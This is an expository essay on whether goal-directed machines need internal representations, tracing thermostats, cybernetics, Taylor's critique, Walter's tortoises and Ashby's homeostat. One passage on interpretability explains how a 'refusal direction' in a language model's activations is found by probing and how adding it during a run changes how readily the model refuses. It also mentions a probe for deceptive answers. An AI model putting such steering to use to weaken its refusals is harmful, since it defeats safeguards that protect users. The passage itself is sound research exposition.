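# Whether Purposive Machine Behaviour Requires Internal Representations of Meaning

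## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A room thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius is about the simplest machine that acts as if it had a goal. A homing torpedo, which turns towards the noise of a ship, also acts this way, as does a language-model agent, a program that uses a text-predicting neural network to carry out tasks in many steps. Such behaviour is purposive, meaning that it tends towards some end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. This definition does not specify what causes the behaviour. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have disagreed over whether the causes must include internal states that mean something.

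An older thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, made of two metals bonded face to face, which bends as it cools because one metal shrinks more than the other. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact nearer to the strip or farther from it, and the position of that contact is the only thing inside the device that corresponds to "20 degrees". Suppose there is a margin of one degree either way. When the room falls to 19 degrees, the strip touches the contact, current flows and the furnace lights. The strip straightens as the room warms, and at 21 degrees the circuit opens again. Between those temperatures, the heating stays on or off as it was. If someone leaves a window open in January, the room falls to 19 degrees sooner and the furnace runs for longer, without anyone touching the dial. Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that the device senses the gap between the present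 state and a target and responds in a way that reduces it.

It is less clear how to describe the strip. Its curve may represent the room's temperature, or it may merely respond to the temperature, as a puddle does when it freezes. Or the strip's position may mean something only to a person who can read the dial.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was insisting on them partly as a provocation. He added that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

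In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the philosopher Robert Brandom groups thermostats with land mines and iron. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and to that extent it sorts them into two kinds, but nobody credits it with knowledge. Brandom, who is expounding the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, then imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but its squawk means nothing to it. The squawk may mean something to us, because we can draw conclusions from it as we do from the needle of a gauge.

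McCarthy and Brandom are not quite contradicting each other, because arguments about the strip tend to run three questions together.

Whether purposive behaviour needs internal states that stand for things is a question about how the machine works. To settle it, one would look for something inside the machine that stands for a condition such as the temperature of the room, and ask whether the behaviour could have come about without it.

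Must a machine's internal states mean something to the machine itself? A parrot can say words without understanding them. Similarly, an internal state might stand for the room's temperature even if nothing in the device understands what it stands for. Someone can therefore hold that purposive machines need representations but deny that the representations mean anything to the machines.

Can the machine's outputs be justified, as opposed to merely caused? If the thermostat's contacts have fused, the furnace will be on during a cold night, but it would have been on in August as well. The output is right and has a cause, but nobody should rely on it. The householder does have grounds for relying on a working thermostat, because its output depends on the temperature. Whether the device itself has any grounds is a separate question. For Sellars, on Brandom's reading, a response counts as a claim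 only if it can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need reasons. A conclusion's rational credentials are whatever entitles it to be accepted as justified, beyond its having a cause. They matter much more for a diagnosis or a proof than for switching on a furnace.

### Representation, content and internal models

"Representation" is the most troublesome word in this debate because different fields use it differently. In machine learning, it usually refers to any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Philosophers have wanted more, since a state can vary with some feature of the world without standing for it. In the loosest usage described in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart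 rate represents their level of excitement. This usage leaves nothing to argue about, since the strip then represents the temperature and rust represents damp.

In the stricter sense that the dispute concerns, a representation is an internal state that stands for something else, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. What makes a state qualify is a large subject of its own. The content of a representation is what it is about or what it represents as true. If a machine's internal state represents the room as being at 17 degrees, its content is "the room is at 17 degrees", and the state is wrong when the room is at 20.

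This definition relies heavily on the possibility of being wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system is misrepresenting where the object is. Measuring the amount of information alone could not reveal this error, because the wearer's internal states vary with the scene as reliably as anyone else's and so carry the same amount of information.

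Suppose a lamp under the thermostat warms the strip to 21 degrees while the rest of the room is at 17, so the furnace stays off. The strip has the right curve for its own temperature, so it is wrong only if its curve is about the room. It is hard to say what would make the curve about the room, apart from the wishes of the people who live there. McCarthy saw that the choice of description matters here. To allow for a faulty thermometer, he would ascribe to the thermostat a belief about what the temperature is, in addition to the beliefs "too cold" and "too hot".

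Many failures involve no error of this kind. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water's temperature. Neither thermostat was mistaken. Hot water kept flowing because a valve had stuck.

The numerals on the dial are an easier case. They have borrowed meaning, the kind a sign or state has only because people give it, as with ink on a page. Scraping them off would not change when the furnace goes on and off. The strip is harder because the device's behaviour depends on it, whatever anyone takes it to mean.

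An internal model, or world model, is more complex than a single representation. It is an internal structure that mirrors how part of the world changes, and that a machine can use to predict or control that part. The thermostat's strip tracks only the present temperature. No part of the thermostat corresponds to how fast the house loses heat, or to nights being colder than afternoons. A controller that stored such facts could light the furnace at five in the morning to have the room warm by six, acting on a predicted temperature. Animals may do something comparable. Baker and colleagues mention place cells, which are brain cells whose activity goes with an animal's location. Some researchers interpret these cells as representing imagined routes through a maze that the mouse has never run. Nothing in the animal's surroundings at that moment corresponds to such a route, so a simple response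 to the surroundings does not explain the activity well.

Every machine of this kind has a policy. An agent's policy is the rule, explicit or not, that determines what it does given its goal and what it observes. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and otherwise change nothing.

### Neural networks, probes and interventions

A neural network's policy is too long to fit on one line, and nobody wrote it down. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, for example one that turns any negative sum into zero. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, such a unit produces 0.5. This number is the unit's activation for that input, and it becomes an input to later units. Once training is over, the weights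 stay the same for every input, but the activations change. Together, the activations make up the network's internal state at that moment.

Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, which are the weights and other adjustable numbers. Researchers don't know how to choose good values for them in advance. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how training sets them instead. The parameters start out random. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then nudges the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg compares the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without being able to say how it works.

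No person writes a network's internal states, for ordinary reasons. There are too many numbers to set by hand, and nobody knows what to set them to. The training objective in the case just described covers only the next word, not what the network should do between input and output. The activations do not exist until an input arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the problem-solving strategies that the company's Claude models acquire in training as inscrutable to their developers.

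A thermostat's manufacturer chose its strip because it bends with temperature, but no engineer chose the activations in a language model to correspond to anything. The model's units are also unlabelled, and Barez and colleagues report that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Even a complete record of the activations therefore doesn't show whether a pattern in them stands for something. That has to be tested by experiment, and two kinds of experiment provide most of the evidence.

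The first tool is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to read some fact off a network's activations. Barez and colleagues work through an example that concerns refusal, the tendency of a language model to turn down certain requests. Researchers collect the activations at one layer for prompts that the model refuses, and again for comparable prompts with which it should comply. Each set of activations is a list of numbers, *h*. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

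*r* = average of *h* over refused prompts − average of *h* over complied-with prompts

For a new prompt, the researcher multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *r* and adds up the products to get a score. A high score means the internal state lies towards the refusing side. Most probes are slightly more elaborate, but the principle is the same.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information being tested for. Running the same test on an untrained network helps show whether that information came from training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes research in which probes recovered the state of a game board from a network's activations, while comparable probes failed on a network with random weights. The information therefore came from training rather than from the architecture alone.

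A probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects. A thermostat's casing warms and cools with the room, so a sensitive instrument could read the temperature from it, but the casing does not control the furnace. Something similar can happen in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthful and deceptive answers by breaking the activations down into component features and altering those features directly. Many of the features to which the probe gave weight worked mainly as readouts, indicating the behaviour without driving it.

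Researchers therefore use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations, to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. The equivalent test on the thermostat would be to hold an ice cube against the strip in a warm room and see whether the furnace lights. In the refusal example, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction *r* to the activations while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αr*, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. Barez and colleagues report that interventions along this direction can strongly alter how readily a model refuses, though how to construct and interpret the direction varies between models. Researchers can also record activations while the model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another. When such changes have the predicted effect, they are evidence that the behaviour depends on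 the altered internal state, but they do not necessarily reveal the rest of the mechanism.

Probes and interventions are the researcher's tools. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* points out that the network runs without them. A probe's score is information for the person who reads it. An intervention gives direct evidence about whether a machine uses an internal state to produce its behaviour. It is much less clear that either tool could establish that the state means anything to the machine.

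### Five positions

The argument has lasted partly because the main positions do not all answer the same question. The cyberneticists of the 1940s held that a machine pursues a goal when feedback about its remaining error steers what it does next. Critics of representation hold that purposive machines, including some far more capable than a thermostat, can work without internal states that stand for anything. Others say that any meaning in a machine's states is borrowed from the people who make and use it. A more conciliatory view is that mechanical and mental descriptions of the same device can both be true, so a full account of its circuit would not refute an account in terms of beliefs and goals. Some theorists argue that a machine that can reach many different goals in changing surroundings must contain a model of those surroundings.

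## The cybernetic view that purpose is behaviour corrected by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to work out where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between an actual state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

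*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) distinguishes behaviouristic from functional study of an object and defines purpose in behaviouristic terms. Behaviouristic study examines the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (any outside event that changes the object). Functional study examines how the object is built and treats its interactions with its surroundings as incidental. An investigator studying a thermostat behaviouristically would record the room's temperature and the state of the furnace without examining the thermostat's internal parts.

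### A classification of behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so the paper narrows the field through a series of divisions, starting with active and passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. The motion of a thrown stone is passive, and so is the flight of a soaring bird, which steers using energy that remains in the air around it.

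Active behaviour is either random or purposeful (the authors' word for purposive), meaning that it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they defended the concept of purpose by appealing to human action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects that purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without the person ordering particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. They regarded this as a physiological fact and thought it explained why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, since the current triggers a movement but not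 a purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejects the common opinion that all machines are purposeful. People build roulette wheels so that they will not favour any result. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because reaching a goal is part of how it works. The paper calls such machines intrinsically purposeful.

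Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then divided purposeful behaviour according to whether feedback guides it. By feedback they meant negative feedback, in which "signals from the goal" hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot. A snake striking at a frog does without such guidance, because the strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter it. Similarly, a machine with no sensitivity to light could hit a lamp if someone aimed it well. They reserved the old philosophical word "teleological", which refers to explanation by ends, for behaviour controlled by feedback.

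The snake example is hard to reconcile with another of their sentences: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." The historian and philosopher of science Auguste Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reads this as a shift between two uses of the word "feed-back". The sight of the frog triggers the snake's strike, whereas the noise of the ship keeps correcting the torpedo's course. In both uses, a signal from the goal has to reach the behaving object.

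The last division separates predictive from non-predictive feedback behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction because the cat has only one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. The paper suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may explain part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

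Each division Rosenblueth and colleagues made picks out one feature that interested them and groups everything else together. They did not claim that nature is divided this way, and noted that one could equally well sort behaviour into continuous and discontinuous. One reason they gave for preferring their scheme was that it applies to both machines and living things, however complex the behaviour.

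### When correction makes the error worse

Error correction does not guarantee success. Suppose a machine starts 8 units to the right of its target, measures its error at each step, and moves back by some multiple *k* of that error. The error left after each step is

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

A machine that corrects half its error at each step has *k* = 0.5, and an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. A machine that corrects two and a half times its error has *k* = 2.5, so each step multiplies the error by −1.5. The minus sign means the machine has crossed to the other side of the target.

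| Multiple of the error corrected (*k*) | Error at successive steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots by so much that the error grows.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same failure in a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine seriously overshoots while following the light one way, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back. If it overshoots again, its swings widen until it misses the light. The paper attributes this to inadequate damping, which makes the feedback positive instead of negative "for certain frequencies of oscillation".

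Frequency matters because real corrections take time to arrive. Suppose a machine corrects its whole error (*k* = 1) but always uses a measurement that is one step old. Without the delay, it would reach the target in a single move. With the delay, its error goes 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The first time the error is 0, the machine still makes a correction of 8 units, which was right for its position one step earlier. At that rate of swinging, the late correction pushes the machine away from the target. If the same delayed machine corrects only half its error, the error goes 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 as the machine settles.

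This arithmetic has a counterpart in medicine. Nahas recounts how Wiener and Bigelow, who had seen machines overcorrect, asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when they tried to pick something up. He replied that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Patients with the condition show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

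Here their outside view of behaviour was scientifically useful, since a fault that engineers knew from machines suggested a testable idea about a part of the brain. The case is evidence that feedback steers the hand, but it is weaker evidence that purpose consists of feedback. The patient still wants to drink, so the injury has damaged the correction of the movement but apparently not the purpose.

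### How little the paper claims about the inside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not say whether a torpedo contains anything that stands for a ship. Its definitions require only that the torpedo's movements depend on signals from the ship in a way that tends to reduce the error. A microphone wired to a rudder could meet this requirement, and so could a machine holding a detailed chart of the enemy fleet.

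Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow came closest to a claim about internal structure when they discussed prediction. They wrote that a machine needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure adequate for "interpreting the luminous input" if it is to anticipate the path of a moving light. They did not say what this interpreting involves or whether it would require an internal model of the light's motion. They also thought that the organisation of the nervous system probably limits how complex a mammal's predictions can be. These remarks suggest that a machine's internal structure affects what it can do, but they leave open whether any of its states have content.

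The authors considered this silence a merit, and their remarks on functional study explain why. Organisms and machines look very different inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines mostly of metal. The human eye takes in a scene through millions of receptors at once, whereas a television receiver of the time built up its picture point by point. If they had defined purpose by what is inside, they would have had to decide which of these differences mattered before comparing a torpedo with a cat. Nahas points out that Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to this theme in 1945, noting that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input.

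Their restraint also helped them with an old difficulty. A goal lies in the future, so explaining behaviour by its goal seems to make a later event cause an earlier one. They thought that this had discredited teleology, and that scientists had discarded the useful notion of purpose along with it. Under their definition, the torpedo turns because of its present error, and a fully deterministic machine can be purposeful. They went further and declared purposefulness "quite independent of causality", which Nahas finds unnecessarily radical. Nahas thinks they most likely meant that talk of causes belongs to functional study and talk of purposes to behaviouristic study.

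Their definition treats purpose as a pattern in what an object does, so it does not require a purposeful object to have representations or any other particular kind of internal state. Producing the pattern might still require some kind of internal state in practice, but the 1943 paper contains no argument either way. Later cyberneticists such as Grey Walter and Ross Ashby approached the question by building machines.

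### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the definitions in the 1943 paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a perfectly still object, such as a boulder in a river, is behaving when other objects move around it. The 1943 paper used the word "correlation" only once and did not define it. Taylor observed that two things are ordinarily correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But it is hard to think of a final state in which an object does not stand in some relation to something else.

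Nahas reports Taylor's conclusion that a roulette wheel would count as purposeful if it were weighted so that it tended to stop at one number. So would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January, because its hands would have come to rest in a definite correlation with an event, the start of the year. The authors had included roulette wheels and clocks among their examples of machines that are not purposeful.

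Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They complained that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly all, if not all, of the earlier paper. By Nahas's account, they accepted one of the consequences and revised their scheme to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. But they insisted that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever is acting.

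*The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, includes Rosenblueth and Wiener's best illustration of this view. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The man on the road, or anyone trying to predict the car's next turn, would find it hard to name one.

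The concession about the compass weakens the definition, however, because it is difficult to see how a definition that includes a compass could exclude a pendulum. A compass needle returns to north after a nudge, much as a pendulum returns to the lowest point of its swing. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses the pendulum as his example of a system that is plainly not goal-directed, and contrasts it with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. The narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback might exclude the pendulum, but Rosenblueth and Wiener were defending the wider notion of purpose.

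Taylor published a rejoinder in which he granted that their discussion had removed some of the difficulties. They had criticised him for not saying what he meant by purpose. He accepted this but denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms, and he now gave a definition. Behaviour is purposive, on his view, when it arises from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief need not be conscious, and Taylor said much the same of desire. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

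He had also argued that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. For example, Nahas notes that Taylor took the torpedo's goal to be the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself. But a record of inputs and outputs shows the torpedo reaching the ship, exploding and destroying itself as well. We call only one of these results the goal because it is the only one the navy cares about. Hans Jonas later argued more broadly that such machines serve purposes without having any.

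Taylor was right that the 1943 definitions of purpose were too broad, and Rosenblueth and Wiener partly admitted this when they revised them. But if purpose requires belief and desire, as Taylor proposed, and both may be unconscious, we still need a way to decide whether an amoeba or a guided torpedo has them, and behaviour is the obvious evidence.

### Searching for what is not there

The car and its mechanical double may be hard to tell apart while the man is on the road. But suppose he has slipped into a house and left by the back door. The driver gets out and searches the rooms for him, even though no light or sound from the man now reaches the driver.

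Nahas reports that Taylor had raised a more extreme version of this problem by pointing out that some goals do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, while others do not exist yet, such as the adult form of a growing organism. In 1918 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a more ordinary case, in which someone hunts for a pin when there may be no pin in the room. In 1959 Israel Scheffler developed the point into a general difficulty for the cybernetic definition, the problem of the missing goal-object.

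Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time. But a person can hunt for a pin that does not exist, and the hunt is still clearly purposeful. No signals from the pin start or steer the search, and there is no final condition in which the searcher and the pin are correlated. Signals from the goal are therefore not necessary for purpose.

Classing the search for a missing pin as non-feedback behaviour does not help, because the snake in that category had a frog in front of it. A search also adjusts as it goes, since someone who finds nothing under the rug tries behind the sofa. *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, the report of the cyberneticists' own conferences, applies the language of self-steering torpedoes to cases in which "a target or a goal could be indicated", but a room without a pin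 contains no such target.

Perry's answer was that the goal is hypothetical. The hunt is related to a pin as a lock is related to a key that would fit it, even if nobody has cut the key. In behavioural terms, the person is hunting for a pin because finding one would end the hunt. This is a considerable improvement, and an observer could test it. Two people might search the same bare room with the same movements, one looking for a pin and the other for a button. If the observer dropped a pin on the floor, only the person looking for a pin would stop searching.

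The test can give the wrong answer, because a fire alarm would stop both people though neither is looking for one. More importantly, an observer could use the test to find out what each person is looking for, but it does not explain the difference between them. Before the pin falls, their surroundings and movements are the same, so the reason a pin would stop only one of them must be something about the searchers themselves.

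The natural proposal is that each searcher has a stored target, an internal state that fixes what would count as success. The searcher would compare what turns up with the target and keep going while the two differ. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point: someone looking for mislaid car keys has a clear goal, but is guided by past experience and not by a future event. Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, a later defence of the feedback account, treats organisms as collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If the searcher is trying to bring about the sight of a pin, then there is an error throughout the search, even if there is no pin to find.

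This preserves the idea that error steers purposive behaviour, and it describes the thermostat better than the 1943 wording did, because a temperature of 20 degrees is not an object that sends out signals. The device senses the room's temperature, and the position of the contact sets the temperature it is compared with.

The cybernetic view then loses its outside perspective, however, because an investigator would have to open the machine to find the stored target or infer it from what the machine does. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted a purpose to be recognisable without speculation about what lies inside. The psychologist Edward Tolman had faced this choice in the 1920s. According to Nahas, Tolman first identified purpose with behaviour itself, until his student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of really inferring it. Tolman soon conceded, but maintained that the inference was still objective. *The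 Things We Do* lists how purpose can be represented in a feedback system among the questions that the early cyberneticists left unanswered.

### Whether a stored target is already a representation

Nahas says that cases like the Grail seem to force us to appeal to something internal, such as a representation of the Grail in the nervous systems of King Arthur's knights. But the claim that the knights have a representation needs more support than the claim that something internal is involved.

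*The Engineering of Purpose* describes the cistern of a flush toilet, in which a float falls with the water and opens a valve, then rises as the tank refills and shuts it. To change the level at which the water stops, the owner slides the float along the link that joins it to the valve. The distance between float and valve is therefore a stored target, and it would still have its effect if the water supply were cut off and the tank never filled again. This distance determines a water level, but to represent one it must also be used as standing for that level and be capable of being wrong about it. It is hard to say what the position of a float could be wrong about. If the tank stops filling too soon, the setting is wrong only by the standards of someone who wanted more water.

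Targets in general fit that definition awkwardly, because a target can go unmet without being false. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees is in a room at 17, the room is supposed to change, so the setting is not a false description of the room. Anyone who counts targets as representations must either widen the definition to include states that specify how things should be, or find something in the target that could be an error.

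Some targets do contain a representation. Suppose the owner of the mislaid keys remembers them as brass when they are steel, and so looks straight at them and moves on. The stored description guided the search, was about those particular keps, and was false of them, so it meets the strict definition. The knights make a different kind of mistake. They believe that there is a Grail to be found, and that belief is separate from the target, which specifies what to look for.

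A machine could search for pins without a description of them. It might move around a room at random with a magnet on its underside, and stop when a piece of steel closes a switch. In a room with no steel, it would search until its battery ran down. The magnet and switch determine what would end the search, but the machine would stop just as readily for a nail as for a pin. Scheffler's problem therefore shows that something in the searcher must do what the 1943 paper attributed to signals from the goal. A switch is enough for this machine, but the owner of the keys seems to need a description that can be false.

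## The view that purposive machines can work without representations

The pin-hunting machine with a magnet underneath is imaginary, but in the late 1940s two British researchers built real machines that were almost as simple and did far more. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, made small wheeled robots that moved towards lights and worked their way round furniture. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, made a set of magnets and switches that regained its balance after he rewired it. Both kinds of machine were purposeful by the 1943 definition, which required only behaviour directed to a goal. Their wiring explains what they did, and no part of it obviously stands for a lamp, a room or a goal.

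People who reject representations conclude from such machines that complicated, goal-like behaviour can arise when a simple mechanism is in constant contact with complicated surroundings. They argue that if the causal links between the mechanism and its surroundings already explain the behaviour, it adds nothing to say that some part of the mechanism stands for something.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

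Walter could not build a model with ten billion cells, so he asked whether a brain's abilities might depend less on the number of its cells than on the ways they connect. He estimated that the number of ways to connect a thousand elements has about 300,000 digits. To test his guess, he built robots, which he called tortoises, with only two elements each.

In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) listed the machine's working parts as two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. One receptor was a photocell, and the other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell out of place. The "nerve cells" were vacuum tubes, each of which worked an electrical relay. The effectors were motors, one driving the front wheel and the other steering it. The photocell sat on the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing.

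| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed |
| Shell pushed out of place | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half |

In the dark, a tortoise travelled in loops because its front wheel kept swivelling as it drove. When moderate light reached the photocell, the steering stopped and the tortoise ran on at whatever angle the wheel had reached. This angle was usually a little off, so the tortoise drifted until the light fell outside the photocell's view. The steering then started again, and each correction left the tortoise better aimed than before. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reproduces notes from about 1960 in which Walter described this as a steady reduction of the aiming error. Yet no part of the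 circuit measured the error. The steering stopped or continued depending on whether the photocell was getting enough light.

When the tortoise bumped into something, its displaced shell connected the output of the valves back to their input, and the valves began to switch the motors back and forth about once a second. The tortoise butted and turned until it was clear, and light did not steer it in the meantime. If the obstacles were not too heavy, it gradually pushed them aside and sometimes seemed to have arranged them neatly against the wall.

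Walter also gave the tortoises a hutch with a lamp and a battery charger inside. A tortoise with a fresh battery swerved away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified the photocell's signal less, so the tortoise responded to the lamp as it would to a moderate light and went in. The circuit contained no gauge of the battery's charge, though an observer might call this behaviour hunger.

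Walter made large claims for the tortoises' behaviour. He credited them with "free-will in the sense of unpredictability" because a tortoise placed between two equal lights went to one of them instead of stopping halfway. It did so because its turning photocell met one light before the other. He also described a tortoise's dance in front of a mirror. The headlamp was on only while the steering motor was running, so when the photocell caught the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, both came on again. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes a bolder version, in which he says the behaviour might pass as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness".

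Holland checked these claims against photographs in which candles on the tortoises' backs trace their paths. The photographs show a tortoise approaching lights and entering the hutch. The surviving mirror photograph does not match the dance Walter drew, and the candle in it was far brighter than the headlamp. No record shows the full recharging cycle working. Walter conceded that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power before they reached the hutch.

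Even if the dance happened exactly as Walter described, it counts against his interpretation. A lamp that goes out when its reflected light reaches a photocell explains every step, and nothing in the circuit stands for the tortoise. Behaviour that looks like self-recognition is therefore weak evidence that a machine represents itself. The tortoises are good evidence that a machine can reach a goal without representing it. It is less clear that they had no representations at all, since the current from the photocell varied with the light and the motors depended on that current.

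### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described the homeostat, a stationary machine that sat on a bench and had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and this current pushed on the other three magnets. As those magnets moved, their units' currents changed and pushed on the first magnet in turn.

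*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives an equation for the motion of each magnet:

acceleration of *xᵢ* = *h* × (*aᵢ₁x₁* + *aᵢ₂x₂* + … + *aᵢₙxₙ*) − *j* × velocity of *xᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the deviation of magnet *i* from its centre, and *aᵢₖ* is the strength and direction of the push that unit *k* gives it. The constant *h* scales the pushes, and *j* is drag. With a single unit that feeds back only into itself, the sum has one term, *ax*. If *a* is negative, a magnet displaced to the right is pushed to the left and settles at the centre. If *a* is positive, the push is outward and the magnet moves further from the centre. With four units there are sixteen values of *a*, and the machine's stability depends on how they combine.

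When a magnet in Ashby's machine swung past about 45 degrees, it closed a relay, and a rotary switch began to step through 25 positions. Each position had its own electrical values, which Ashby had copied from a published table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping while the magnet stayed past the limit. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Once the machine reached a combination that brought the magnets back, the relays opened and that combination stayed in place.

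Ashby called a system ultrastable if it has an ordinary feedback loop that corrects disturbances and a second loop that changes the first when the first fails to keep certain variables within limits. In an animal, these are what he called essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within a certain range for the animal to live.

He tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to be stable. He then reversed the connection again. This time the next three values were unstable and the fourth was stable.

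He contrasts the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it turns every small roll into a bigger one and persists "in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but at a certain angle its connections would start to change, and they would keep changing until the aeroplane levelled out.

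In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre so that they could only move together. He had not anticipated this when he built the machine. The system became unstable, its switches moved, and it settled again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, which showed that the new settings depended on the fibre. Ashby was willing to say that they "took notice of" it. An engineer could perhaps have inferred from the settings that the fibre was there, but the homeostat made no such inference. It stopped changing its settings when its magnets stayed within bounds, and would have done so whatever the reason the settings worked.

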